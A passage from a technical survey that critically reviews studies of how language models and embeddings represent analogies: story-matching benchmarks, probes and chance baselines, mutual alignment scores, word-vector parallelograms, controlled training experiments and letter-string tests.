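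One hard example uses the proverb "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty". In the source story, a new CEO rushes to buy a startup and learns months later that the bid is costing the company a fortune. In the analogous story, somebody looks back on burning a turkey by putting too much oil in the fryer. In the distractor, another new CEO wants to change a laptop's microchip and finds that the whole laptop needs a new design. The source and its analogue share a lesson, but they have fewer matching events than Anna's and Alex's stories about lost belongings, so sharing a proverb is a looser standard than sharing a plot. People still chose the intended story 96 percent of the time, and 91 percent when a far analogy competed with a distractor that resembled the source.

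Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, chose the right story 1 percent of the time in that hardest condition. This is weak evidence against embeddings because the result follows almost entirely from the design. To get far analogies, Sourati and colleagues used Sentence-BERT itself to find the story farthest from each source among those with the same proverb.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used these stories to study hidden states directly. They removed badly written stories, ran the remaining 872 through models from Meta's Llama 3 family, and represented each story as one vector. They then scored candidate stories against a source story, using either cosine similarity or small probes trained on labelled examples. The goal was to rank stories with the same proverb as the source first.

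Their main measure is mean average precision. If $R$ of the candidates are correct and they end up at ranks $r_1<r_2<\dots<r_R$, the average precision for one source is

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{j}{r_j},$$

and the mean is taken over all sources. With two correct stories at ranks 1 and 4, for example, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75.

In the one-billion-parameter model, the best probe scored 0.351, a simpler linear probe 0.347, and cosine similarity 0.324. McGovern and colleagues describe this performance as moderate but consistent.

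### What chance would look like

Whether 0.35 is moderate depends on what guessing would score, and the paper does not say. It gives the numbers of correct and incorrect candidates only as placeholders, *X* and *Y*. For $R$ correct stories among $N$ candidates in random order, the expected average precision is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[H_N+\frac{R-1}{N-1}\,(N-H_N)\right],\qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N.$$

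The paper's prompting experiment can be used to estimate the numbers for the formula. In that experiment, the models scored 20 candidate stories at a time. The smallest Llama model got a mean average precision of 0.349 and ranked a correct story above an incorrect one 49 percent of the time. Guessing gives 50 percent whatever the mixture of candidates, so the model was in effect guessing. Its mean average precision is close to the 0.353 that the formula gives for five correct stories among 20.

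If the probes were tested on the same mixture, their score of 0.35 is also at chance. A second measure, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct story, fits this reading: random guesses would score 0.47, and the best probe scored 0.46. Cosine similarity would be slightly worse than chance, which is expected when some of the correct stories were chosen for being far away. Individual layers scored between 0.33 and 0.35, and chance would also produce similar scores across layers.

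McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes narrative parallels weakly. The scores are also consistent with the probes having detected nothing, although a weak probe can miss information that the model does encode. The probes had only 872 stories to learn from, and the model is very small by current standards.

Larger models can do the task. When prompted, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82 and ranked a correct story above an incorrect one 89 percent of the time. Both are closed models, so the study could not probe their hidden states. The prompts contained all the stories and asked for a comparison, so the results do not show how similar the models' representations would be if they read each story separately.

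### Parallel phrases in Latin sermons

The title *When Models Know More Than They Say* refers to a different task. Augustine's sermons contain runs of phrases with the same form, such as (in translation) "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened, health might be wounded, life might die". The task is to take one phrase and rank the phrases parallel to it above others from the same sermon. The best probe scored 0.93, while the prompted Llama models scored 0.17 to 0.18. McGovern and colleagues infer that these models contain knowledge of rhetorical structure that prompting doesn't elicit.

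A much simpler classifier, which used only the distance between two phrases, did better than the probe, scoring 0.984. Distance is informative because parallel phrases are usually next to each other. Adding the hidden states raised the classifier's score only to 0.985.

The probe could have picked up distance indirectly. The model processed each sermon as a whole, and hidden states at neighbouring positions tend to be alike because they draw on much the same context. A probe that selected similar states would then select neighbours. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove spatial cues, so the prompted models mostly lacked this very strong clue. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 therefore can't show how much information about rhetoric the models represent beyond what appears in their answers.

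GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 when prompted, so the parallels can be recognized from the phrases alone. A test of whether the Llama models also represent them would need incorrect candidates that are as close to the given phrase as the correct ones.

### Plot summaries from Wikipedia

The largest comparison of story embeddings is SemEval-2026 Task 4, the contest that supplied Anna's, Brian's and Alex's stories. Each test item has an anchor story and two candidates, all of them plot summaries of four to eight sentences from Wikipedia. An embedding is right if it places the anchor closer to the candidate that people judged more similar to it.

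Hatzel and colleagues selected hard items on purpose. Two random plots rarely have anything in common, so they used *story-emb*, an embedding model that members of the team had earlier trained on stories, to find candidates similar to the anchor. This model still responds to ordinary sentence similarity. To reduce the effect, they subtracted part of the similarity according to e5, the general model from which *story-emb* was made:

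$$\text{score}=\text{sim}_{\text{story}}-0.5\,\big(\text{sim}_{\text{sentence}}\big)^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ mostly at 1.5 or 2. One candidate was the story with the highest score, and the other came from the top 2 percent. Finally, they asked two commercial language models for an answer and kept only the items on which the models disagreed.

People found these items hard too. Agreement between annotators was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator picks the best answer 78 percent of the time, and that at most 89 percent of the published answers are right. Annotators also ticked the reasons that had mattered to them, choosing theme in 99 percent of cases, course of action in 70 percent and outcome in 42 percent. Agreement on these reasons was close to chance, so they are a rough guide, but the answers seem to reflect theme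 at least as much as the sequence of events.

| Method | Accuracy on 400 items |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.00% |
| Counting shared words | 56.25% |
| MiniLM, a small embedding model | 58.50% |
| *story-emb* | 63.25% |
| e5 | 66.75% |
| Best contest entry that embeds each story separately | 72.00% |

*story-emb* did worse than e5, even though it is e5 with further training on stories. But both candidates were chosen because *story-emb* rated them as similar to the anchor, so the test consists largely of cases it can't separate. Hatzel and colleagues call the task essentially adversarial towards their model and warn against comparing it with other models on this data. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training on stories helps.

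The winning entry used a language model to extract each story's course of action, then embedded only that description with a Google embedding model. Writing out the structure makes it easier to find, so the score of 72 percent partly reflects the extraction step. The runner-up scored 71.25 percent, a difference of three items out of 400. It used the same embedding model and removed the dominant directions from its vectors, a correction similar to one Parupudi tested on sentences.

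Removing names, another possible way to bring out the plot, helped only one of four embedding models in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Tran and Dinh, 2026). Tran and Dinh replaced each name with a placeholder such as "Character_A", using the same one throughout a story. Accuracy rose from 66.50 to 69.25 percent in their best model but fell by 0.75 to 3.25 points in the other three. Either names are not the main obstacle for these models, or the placeholders cause problems of their own.

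Entries that matched people's judgments more often also tended to place stories of the same genre near each other, with a correlation of 0.67. Genre and plot overlap, because a detective story requires an investigation and a romance requires a couple. An embedding could therefore do fairly well by sorting stories into genres, without representing who does what to whom. Comparing candidate stories from a single genre would help to separate the effect of plot from that of genre.

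### A relation inside one sentence

When both texts are in one prompt, researchers can study how information passes from one to the other. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for sentences and stories. The sentences have the form "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the correct continuation is George Orwell.

They kept each of these sentences only if the model could name both authors when asked directly, so that missing knowledge could not explain a wrong answer. They also dropped a sentence if the model answered correctly without the words "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen" or without the name "Jane Austen", since it then didn't need the analogy. For each of three models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they sampled 500 sentences that the model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

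The first method, attention knockout, prevents the last word of the prompt from attending to a chosen earlier word over a range of layers. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers often made right answers wrong and changed wrong ones, and the information from "Jane Austen" mattered at slightly earlier layers than the information from *1984*. So at the last word, the model seems to get its information about the first pair from the name "Jane Austen". When the model's original answer was wrong, blocking "as" in early to middle layers also had a large effect.

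To find out what those states contain, Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model generate a description of it. The second prompt gave three solved examples, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and then "*Persuasion* is to" followed by the copied state. They counted the relation as decoded if the model continued with "author of". They used another prompt to check whether the model could describe the entity itself.

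The model could describe the entities about equally well whether its original answer was right or wrong, but the relation was much harder to decode when the answer was wrong. This fits the idea that success depends on the relation as well as on knowledge of each item.

The decoding is weaker evidence that the relation was already in the copied state. The second prompt names *Persuasion*, so the model might work out "author of" while processing that prompt, even if the copied state carried only "Jane Austen". For *1984*, the second prompt includes the answer, George Orwell. The difference between right and wrong answers is harder to explain this way, because the second prompt was equally helpful in both cases. But the right and wrong answers come from different sentences, and some relations may be easier both to apply and to describe.

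### Finding a relation and applying it

A model could fail because it did not find the relation in the first pair, or because it found it but did not apply it to the second pair. Lee and colleagues tried to tell these apart with two experiments on wrong answers, which covered only authors, composers and official languages.

The researchers first replaced the opening pair with another pair that had the same relation and had led to a correct answer elsewhere. When this did not help, they copied the hidden state from the second item of the pair, such as the author's name, into the position of the word "as".

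| Errors corrected | Gemma 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new opening pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By copying the state, among the remaining errors | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| By either method | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

So about a third of the errors depended on the particular example. Lee and colleagues take the effect of copying as evidence that models often encode the relation but fail to apply it. Earlier research they cite found that people, by contrast, can fairly easily apply a relation once they have it.

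The copying experiment is an intervention, so it shows that the state at the author's name can affect the answer. But that state contains information about the author as well as the relation, and the experiment copies all of it. The gains in the table also come from the best combination of layers the researchers tried, so they are probably partly due to luck.

### A probe for analogous stories

For stories, Lee and colleagues used 360 multiple-choice questions that Cheng and colleagues built from their story pairs. One source story reads: "Carbonic acid in rainwater breaks down rock. Plants grow in rock." In the analogous story, salty ocean water erodes metal and corals thrive on it. In the distractor, growing plant roots break up rock and plant acids dissolve it.

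Each model chose between the analogue and the distractor twice, once with the options in each order, and a question counted as right only if both choices were correct. Random guessing would get 25 percent of questions right. Gemma 2 9B got 61 percent, Qwen 2.5 14B 55 percent and Llama 2 13B 42 percent.

Lee and colleagues then paired each source story with its analogue and with its distractor, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The probe read a single attention head's output at the last token, after the model had processed both stories. In Qwen, accuracy rose through the early layers and averaged 82.9 percent in layers 20 to 30, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers conclude that the model develops a representation of analogical structure in its middle layers.

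A probe could reach such a score by detecting word overlap. Cheng and colleagues chose each distractor because its nouns are similar to those in the source, and chose the analogues from pairs rated low for entity similarity. In the example, the distractor repeats "acid", "rock" and "plants", and the analogue repeats none of them. Picking the story that shares nouns with the source as the distractor would work here without any information about erosion or growth. Induction heads show that attention is well suited to finding repeated words, so the last token could easily carry this signal.

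Lee and colleagues describe the probe as separating analogical from lexically similar stories, but the rule about nouns also separates them. The rise through the layers does not show whether the probe relies on structure or repeated words, because the model needs several layers to bring either kind of information about both stories to the last token. Lee and colleagues report no baseline that uses only word overlap. The ratings in the original dataset would allow a better test. A probe that separated far analogies from pairs with low ratings for both entities and relations could not rely on shared nouns.

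The example also shows that distractors can share structure. Acid breaking down rock and plant acids dissolving rock are nearly the same event. Cheng and colleagues chose the distractors based on their nouns and did not require their relations to differ.

### The mutual alignment score

The second experiment on stories is less exposed to the problem of shared nouns. Lee and colleagues took the hidden state of every token in the source and in a candidate story, at the same layer, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair:

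$$M_{ij}=\cos(s_i,c_j).$$

A source token $i$ and a candidate token $j$ are a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token. The mutual alignment score is

$$\mathrm{MAS}=\frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m,n)},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the two stories.

Suppose the source is "acid breaks rock", the analogue is "water erodes metal" and the distractor is "rock shelters roots". The similarities below are invented.

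| | water | erodes | metal | rock | shelters | roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **acid** | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| **breaks** | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| **rock** | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

In the analogue, "acid" is most similar to "water", and "water" is most similar to "acid", so they match. "Breaks" and "erodes" match in the same way, as do "rock" and "metal". The score is 3/3, or 1.

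Each of the three source words is most similar to "rock" in the distractor. That "rock" is most similar to "rock" in the source, at 0.90, so this pair is the only mutual match and the distractor scores 1/3. Both candidates have an average similarity of 0.40, so averaging over all the tokens would not distinguish them.

When the models answered correctly, the analogue scored higher than the distractor throughout the layers, and the difference was largest in the middle. When they answered wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers, and the analogue scored only slightly higher in the middle ones. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

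A repeated word usually forms a mutual match with itself, as "rock" does in the table. Word overlap therefore raises the distractor's score, which makes the result Lee and colleagues found harder to get. Computing the score also involves no training on labelled pairs, so the score can't reflect a rule learned from them, such as "shared nouns mean distractor".

Sentence form is a more serious problem. Hidden states carry information about grammar and position, so verbs in the middle of two sentences may match for that reason alone. The analogues often copy the source's form because a language model wrote them from the source. In one pair from the dataset, Tom has the key to an entrance and realizes it is the wrong key, while Jane has the password to a website and realizes it is the wrong password. The two stories match almost clause by clause. The distractors were written for other sources,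 so there is no reason to expect them to match this closely. A test with reworded analogues would show how much of the score depends on this shared form.

If it does survive, the mutual alignment score would be the closest this literature comes to measuring a mapping, because it pairs parts of one story with parts of another. But the score is calculated from numbers copied from the model, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether altering the matches changed the answer, so the models may not use them.

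### Reading stories together and apart

The source story comes first in such a prompt, so only the candidate's hidden states can change through the comparison. When "water" matches "acid", the two may have been alike from the start, or attention may have made "water" more like "acid" during the comparison. Lee and colleagues calculated the score only for prompts that set the task, so both explanations remain possible.

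SemEval-2026 allows a rough comparison between embedding each story separately and processing all three together, because it had a track for each method with the same kind of items. The best system that could process the stories together was right 78.00 percent of the time, about as often as a single annotator, compared with 72.00 percent for the best system that embedded them separately. Hatzel and colleagues got 79.25 and 73.75 percent by combining the top entries within each track, so the gap does not depend on one team.

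Reading the stories together does not always give a clear advantage. GPT-4o mini, with a simple prompt, scored 67.00 percent, almost the same as the 66.75 percent from e5's plain embeddings. The selection of items probably lowers the scores of prompted models in particular, because Hatzel and colleagues discarded every item on which two language models agreed. In their pilot study, without that filter, language models solved the task very well. The top systems that compared stories directly also used far more computation, including repeated answers and majority votes, which may explain some of their lead.

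A cleaner experiment would use one open model for both conditions. Researchers could calculate the mutual alignment score from the model's hidden states as it reads each story separately, and again after it has read both in one prompt. If the analogue scored higher in both cases, the model would represent the stories as similar by default. If it scored higher only in the joint prompt, the model would be building the match as it compares the stories, which is closer to what Chalmers, French and Hofstadter thought analogy requires.

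## How training produces shared structure

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. This doesn't explicitly require the model to represent relations or patterns, but it can favour shared structure because different contexts often have the same continuation.

In the simplest case, a model scores each possible next word $k$ by $w_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w_k$ is a list of output weights for that word, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the actual next word is $y$, training moves the hidden state roughly in the direction

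$$w_y-\sum_k p_k\,w_k.$$

Early in training, the probabilities hardly depend on the context, so this direction depends mostly on $y$. "A chair is used for" and "a sofa is used for" can both continue with "resting", so training pushes their hidden states in the same direction. If *chair* starts at (1, 0, 0) and *sofa* at (0, 1, 0), adding (0, 0, 2) to both raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. If the model then learns to predict "furniture" from the third coordinate of *sofa*, it will tend to predict "furniture" for *chair* too. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) bases its proofs on this effect.

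The argument gives a reason to expect reuse but doesn't guarantee it, because a model with enough capacity could store the facts about chairs and sofas separately and predict its training text equally well. Researchers have therefore looked for the conditions that lead to reuse, first in word counts and then in small models whose training data they control.

### From word counts to parallel offsets

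Word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often words appear near each other. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace the usual derivation of the parallelogram to an assumption about ratios. For every nearby word $\chi$,

$$\frac{P(\chi\mid\text{king})}{P(\chi\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{P(\chi\mid\text{man})}{P(\chi\mid\text{woman})}.$$

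The following invented counts satisfy it exactly.

| Nearby word | *man* | *woman* | *king* | *queen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| beard | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| dress | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

"Beard" is four times as common near *man* as near *woman*, and four times as common near *king* as near *queen*. Logarithms turn these equal ratios into equal differences. In base 2, the counts for *man* become (0, 3, 1), *woman* (0, 1, 3), *king* (4, 2, 0) and *queen* (4, 0, 2), so *king* − *man* + *woman* is (4, 0, 2), the same as *queen*. With the raw counts, the same sum gives (16, −2, 7), but *queen* is (16, 1, 4).

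The word vectors inherit this pattern if their dot products reproduce the pointwise mutual information (PMI),

$$v_i\cdot v_\chi=\log\frac{P(i,\chi)}{P(i)P(\chi)}=\log P(\chi\mid i)-\log P(\chi).$$

The last term is the same for all four words, so it cancels, and the equal ratios imply

$$(v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{queen}}-v_{\text{man}}+v_{\text{woman}})\cdot v_\chi=0\quad\text{for every }\chi.$$

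If the vectors $v_\chi$ span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. The expression in brackets must therefore be zero, and the four words form a parallelogram.

Real text satisfies the assumption only approximately. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) gives a proof with explicit error terms. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) derives a looser condition, under which the two steps are parallel but can differ in length. *Austria*, *Vienna*, *Switzerland* and *Bern* formed this shape in Gemma's cleaned hidden states.

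Korchinski and colleagues also explain why the ratios should match at all. In their model, a word is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(d)}$, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others:

$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}P^{(k)}\big(\alpha_i^{(k)},\alpha_j^{(k)}\big).$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum with one term per attribute. Changing a word from masculine to feminine changes one term, by an amount that doesn't depend on whether the word is also royal. The step from *king* to *queen* therefore equals the step from *man* to *woman*.

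This explains an odd finding from earlier experiments, that the parallelogram appears even when no sentence has *king* near *queen* or *man* near *woman*. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and 65,536 pairwise entries. Deleting every entry for two words that differ only in gender removes 256 entries, or 0.4 percent, and the rest are enough to preserve the gender direction. When Korchinski and colleagues made a similar deletion in counts from Wikipedia, accuracy on analogies fell very little. A program can therefore learn the shared direction without reading any text that compares the two pairs.

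Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the account to relations that do not form parallelograms. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that the vector for month number $x$ then has leading coordinates proportional to

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{12}\right),$$

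which places the months on a circle. The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so no single offset means "next month". What the steps share is a rotation of 30 degrees. The predicted circle matches both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of a large language model. It also survives the removal of every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary with the season. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same approach to hierarchies of concepts.

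This is the best evidence that ordinary text can produce shared geometry, since the statistics come from real text and the predictions extend to a large model. But the account covers only relations between word meanings. A plot also depends on who did what to whom, which pairwise counts don't record. For example, "Dan found Anna's purse" and "Anna found Dan's purse" contribute the same pairs of words.

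### Two sets of entities with the same relations

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models on data in which one set of entities copies the relations of another. Their example is Gentner's comparison of the solar system with the atom. Written in the style of the task, the training facts would include:

- sun, *r*, planet
- nucleus, *r*, electron
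- sun, *f*, nucleus

The token *f* means "has as its counterpart". The test is whether the model completes "planet, *f*" with "electron", a fact that was not in its training data. It can do this only if it represents planets and electrons as having the same place in their own sets.

The actual entities and relations are arbitrary tokens. By default, there are 10,000 relation labels and two sets of ten entities. Every ordered pair in the first set gets a random label, and the corresponding pair in the second set gets the same one. The model also trains on two-step facts, which follow one relation and then another. Minegishi and colleagues hold back a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the counterpart facts for testing.

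A transformer with one layer and one attention head first memorized the training facts, then learned to complete new two-step facts, and only later learned to find new counterparts. With ten entities there are only ten counterpart facts, so the default test has one question per run, and the published curves average three runs. This last ability also appeared in experiments with 100 entities, which allow more test questions.

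Finding counterparts was much more fragile than two-step reasoning:

- With 100 relation labels, the ability never appeared. With 1,000, the model learned it and later lost it.
- It failed to appear when the researchers removed many of the relations or held back 90 percent of the counterpart facts. Mislabelling some of the copied relations lowered accuracy steadily.
- Mild weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, made the ability appear sooner, and strong weight decay prevented it.
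- Models with 64 coordinates almost never learned it. Those with 128 or 256 did better than those with 512.

Deeper models also did worse at first, but they recovered when Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, so the initial result is weak evidence about the effect of depth itself.

The model's failure with 100 labels suggests that it relied on labels that were nearly unique. The first set has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 labels, almost every label belongs to just one pair in each set, so matching the labels is almost enough to show which pairs correspond. With 100 labels, many pairs share a label, and the model would have to compare each entity's whole pattern of relations. Ordinary relations are not nearly unique, since a relation such as "found" holds between a great many pairs of people and things.

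### Dirichlet energy

To see what changes inside the model, Minegishi and colleagues measure how close counterparts are with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. In this experiment, the links join counterparts.

In an invented example, *sun* is at (0, 0), *nucleus* at (3, 4) and *planet* at (1, 0). Only *sun* and *nucleus* are counterparts. Their squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, and the sum counts the link once in each direction, so the energy is 50. *Planet* is close to *sun* but adds nothing to the energy, because the two aren't counterparts. If training moves *nucleus* to (1, 1), the squared distance becomes 2 and the energy falls to 4.

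The energy also falls if every vector shrinks. Halving the original coordinates reduces the energy to 12.5 without changing the arrangement. The measure also doesn't detect whether steps are parallel. Two pairs of counterparts joined by identical steps of length 5 form a parallelogram, but their energy is 100.

In the small model, the energy fell substantially before the model began to find new counterparts. A separate measure, which compared the vector for *f* with the difference between each entity and its counterpart, did track parallel steps, and it rose with accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model finds a counterpart by addition, $e_t\approx e_s+f$, so controlled training has again produced the parallelogram. They acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. For example, they did not push the counterparts apart to see whether the model could still find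 them.

They also looked for the same signs in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. In this test the model's weights stay fixed, and the prompt supplies all the facts. It states that entity 1 has relation *a* to entity 2 and *b* to entity 3, that entity 6 has *a* to 4 and *b* to 7, and that 6 is the counterpart of 1. The counterpart of 3 should then be 7. The smaller Gemma gave 7 a probability of 74 percent. In both Gemma models, the energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed the same trend, and the larger Gemma also showed it on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice word analogies.

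However, a model could also solve the prompt by matching positions, since entity 3 is the last item in the first group and 7 is the last in the second. The result also depends heavily on the format. When Minegishi and colleagues removed the angle brackets and the letter "e" that marked the entities, the probability of 7 dropped to 9 percent, and the model preferred 6. Measuring the energy for entities that are not counterparts would show whether counterparts in particular move together in late layers, or whether all the entities do.

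### Analogy as a shared property

Xu and colleagues can prove more because they define analogy more narrowly, as inferring that two things with some properties in common also share another. For example, if chairs and sofas are both used for resting (the similarity premise), and sofas are furniture (the attribution premise), then chairs are probably furniture too.

They regard this as consistent with Gentner's theory, but it is closer to what she calls literal similarity. The chair and the sofa have the same relation to the same thing, resting, whereas the atom and the solar system share a relation that connects entirely different things in each.

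Their model is a much simplified transformer that reads two tokens, an entity and a relation, and computes

$$f(X)=\lambda\,W\,V\,X\,\alpha.$$

$X$ holds the two token vectors, $\alpha$ holds the attention weights, $V$ is the value matrix, $W$ is an output layer, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. The token vectors all start at right angles to each other, so no two entities are alike before training. The three main theorems cover different orders of training.

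1. **All facts together.** The model reaches a point where it draws every conclusion correctly. The vectors $V\cdot$*chair* and $V\cdot$*sofa* have a cosine close to 1.
2. **Similarity first.** The model learns what chairs and sofas are used for, and afterwards that sofas are furniture. It again draws every conclusion correctly.
3. **Similarity completed last.** The model first learns that chairs are used for resting and that sofas are furniture, and only then that sofas are used for resting. It fits all the facts but does no better than guessing at the conclusions, and the two vectors stay almost at right angles.

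The theorems hold with high probability if the vectors have many coordinates and the initial weights and training steps are small. The first theorem also requires the similarity facts to be repeated often enough, although in experiments the model succeeded without extra repetition. Training adjusts the attention and value weights before the output layer.

### Why the order matters

In the third theorem, *chair* and *sofa* have different continuations during the first phase, so training does not make their vectors more similar. The model associates "furniture" with a direction specific to *sofa*. When it later learns that sofas are also for resting, it can add this fact without adding any of that direction to the vector for *chair*.

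The proof's setup makes failure more likely because the second phase changes only the output layer. With the value matrix fixed, the two vectors cannot move closer together. But Xu and colleagues also trained all the layers at once, in a one-layer transformer and in GPT-2, and both models still drew fewer than 1 percent of the conclusions correctly when trained in this order. The two vectors in each model did become somewhat alike, with cosines of about 0.44 and 0.43, but too late to help.

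The researchers then trained three existing language models further on sentences about everyday objects.

| Correct conclusions | All together | Similarity first | Similarity completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The order has the predicted effect, but the models' earlier training data almost certainly included the fact that chairs are furniture, so the scores reflect both new inferences and earlier learning. Recency could also explain the effect, because a model just trained on sentences about what things are used for may be less likely to name a category.

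In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cosines between whole hidden states did not clearly separate the three orders. The separation became clear only after Xu and colleagues kept just the strongest 20 percent of certain activations, so the geometric explanation is less certain for larger models.

### What makes symbol abstraction heads appear

Unlike shared properties and matching labels, the ABA and ABB patterns do not depend on particular tokens. Li and Webb asked what leads a model to represent such a pattern independently of the tokens. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. Each training input was a complete example followed by an incomplete one.

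Their main measure is an intervention. They average the hidden states at the third item over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, which gives $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$. In a new ABA prompt they then replace one average with the other at every layer:

$$z\leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B.$$

The *flip rate* is the proportion of prompts on which the model switches to the answer the other rule would give. A high rate means the model uses a representation of the rule that works for new tokens.

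| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens tied to one role, A or B | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

With 200 examples, the models failed on new prompts. The second row is more informative because those models were almost always right on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. If a token always fills role A, a model can learn that association and ignore the pattern. When Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time, models with a small vocabulary and tokens fully tied to roles failed. The comparison of two rules with ten is harder to interpret because the ten rules also used longer patterns of five items.

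These flip rates are from when each model first reached high accuracy. With the two smallest vocabularies, the rate rose sharply after much more training, although accuracy had already levelled off. A model can therefore solve the task with a shortcut and develop the more abstract representation later. A model with half a million parameters instead of 86 million took longer to learn the task, but had a flip rate of 96 percent as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

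Architecture mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at 100 percent both when the researchers gave each position its own weights in the processing blocks and when they used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. It fell to about 90 percent when a small network replaced the dot product in attention. Even a plain network without attention reached 100 percent, though it needed about twice as many training steps.

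A high flip rate does not establish that a model has symbol abstraction heads, because a network without attention heads also has a high flip rate. This also strengthens the suspicion that "A" and "B" are positions, because the plain network receives five tokens in fixed slots and can solve the task by learning which slot to copy from. Li and Webb identified symbol abstraction heads separately in the standard transformer. They suspect that the symbolic induction and retrieval heads missing from their transformers require more varied rules.

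### From controlled training to ordinary text

These experiments make it plausible that prediction alone can produce shared structure, because none of the models was trained to do anything else. They are weaker evidence that prediction on ordinary text does so. In each experiment, the researchers built the match into the data by giving every relation an exact copy, stating the shared property of each pair of objects in the same words, or making every prompt follow one of a few rules. Real stories correspond only partly, and nothing marks where they do. Noise and missing relations are also normal in text. In Minegishi and colleagues' task, noise made the model worse at finding counterparts, and too many missing relations kept it from learning to find them.

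Li and Webb found that variety mattered most, and ordinary text has far more variety than any of these tasks. But more text does not necessarily add variety of the relevant kind. Li and Webb's models did not use the pattern when tokens and roles always went together, and plots and genres often go together too. Representing the plot separately helps a model less when it can predict the plot from the genre, which could partly explain why separately embedded stories group more by topic than by plot.

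A larger model could be more or less likely to learn shared structure. Spare capacity seems to have helped Li and Webb's larger model find a shortcut, but large language models also train on far more text than they could store fact by fact, which could favor shared structure. Experiments on small models trained on artificial facts and patterns cannot show which effect is stronger.

A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on stories with the same plots. Each plot would appear in only one setting in the first model's training data and in many settings in the second's. Researchers would then test both models on familiar plots in settings that were new for those plots. If only the second model had a plot representation that researchers could swap without changing the names and objects, the results on tokens would extend to plots.

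## What analogy tests show about the structure models use

Analogy tests can give a model problems that keep a familiar structure but replace the familiar content. Researchers can run them on large commercial models, which few are able to retrain to find out where the models' abilities come from. If accuracy holds up, the model probably doesn't depend on those particular items having been in its training data. If accuracy falls, part of what the model does must be specific to the items or to the layout of the problem. These tests can rule out some explanations of what happens inside a model, though they don't reveal its hidden states.

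### One problem in two alphabets

The best-documented dispute is about letter strings, the material that Copycat works on. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* changes to *i j k m*. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 many problems of this kind, along with word analogies, digit puzzles and story analogies. On most types of letter-string problem, GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired the ability to reason by analogy without any training on the task.

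But the ordinary alphabet is common in training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar runs of letters. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), therefore shuffled the alphabet at random. The prompt gives the new alphabet in full. One such alphabet starts with *x y l k w b f z t n*, continues with *j r q a h v g m u* and ends with *o p d i c s e*. The table shows the same problem in both alphabets and as positions in the alphabet.

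| Version | Example | Question | Answer |
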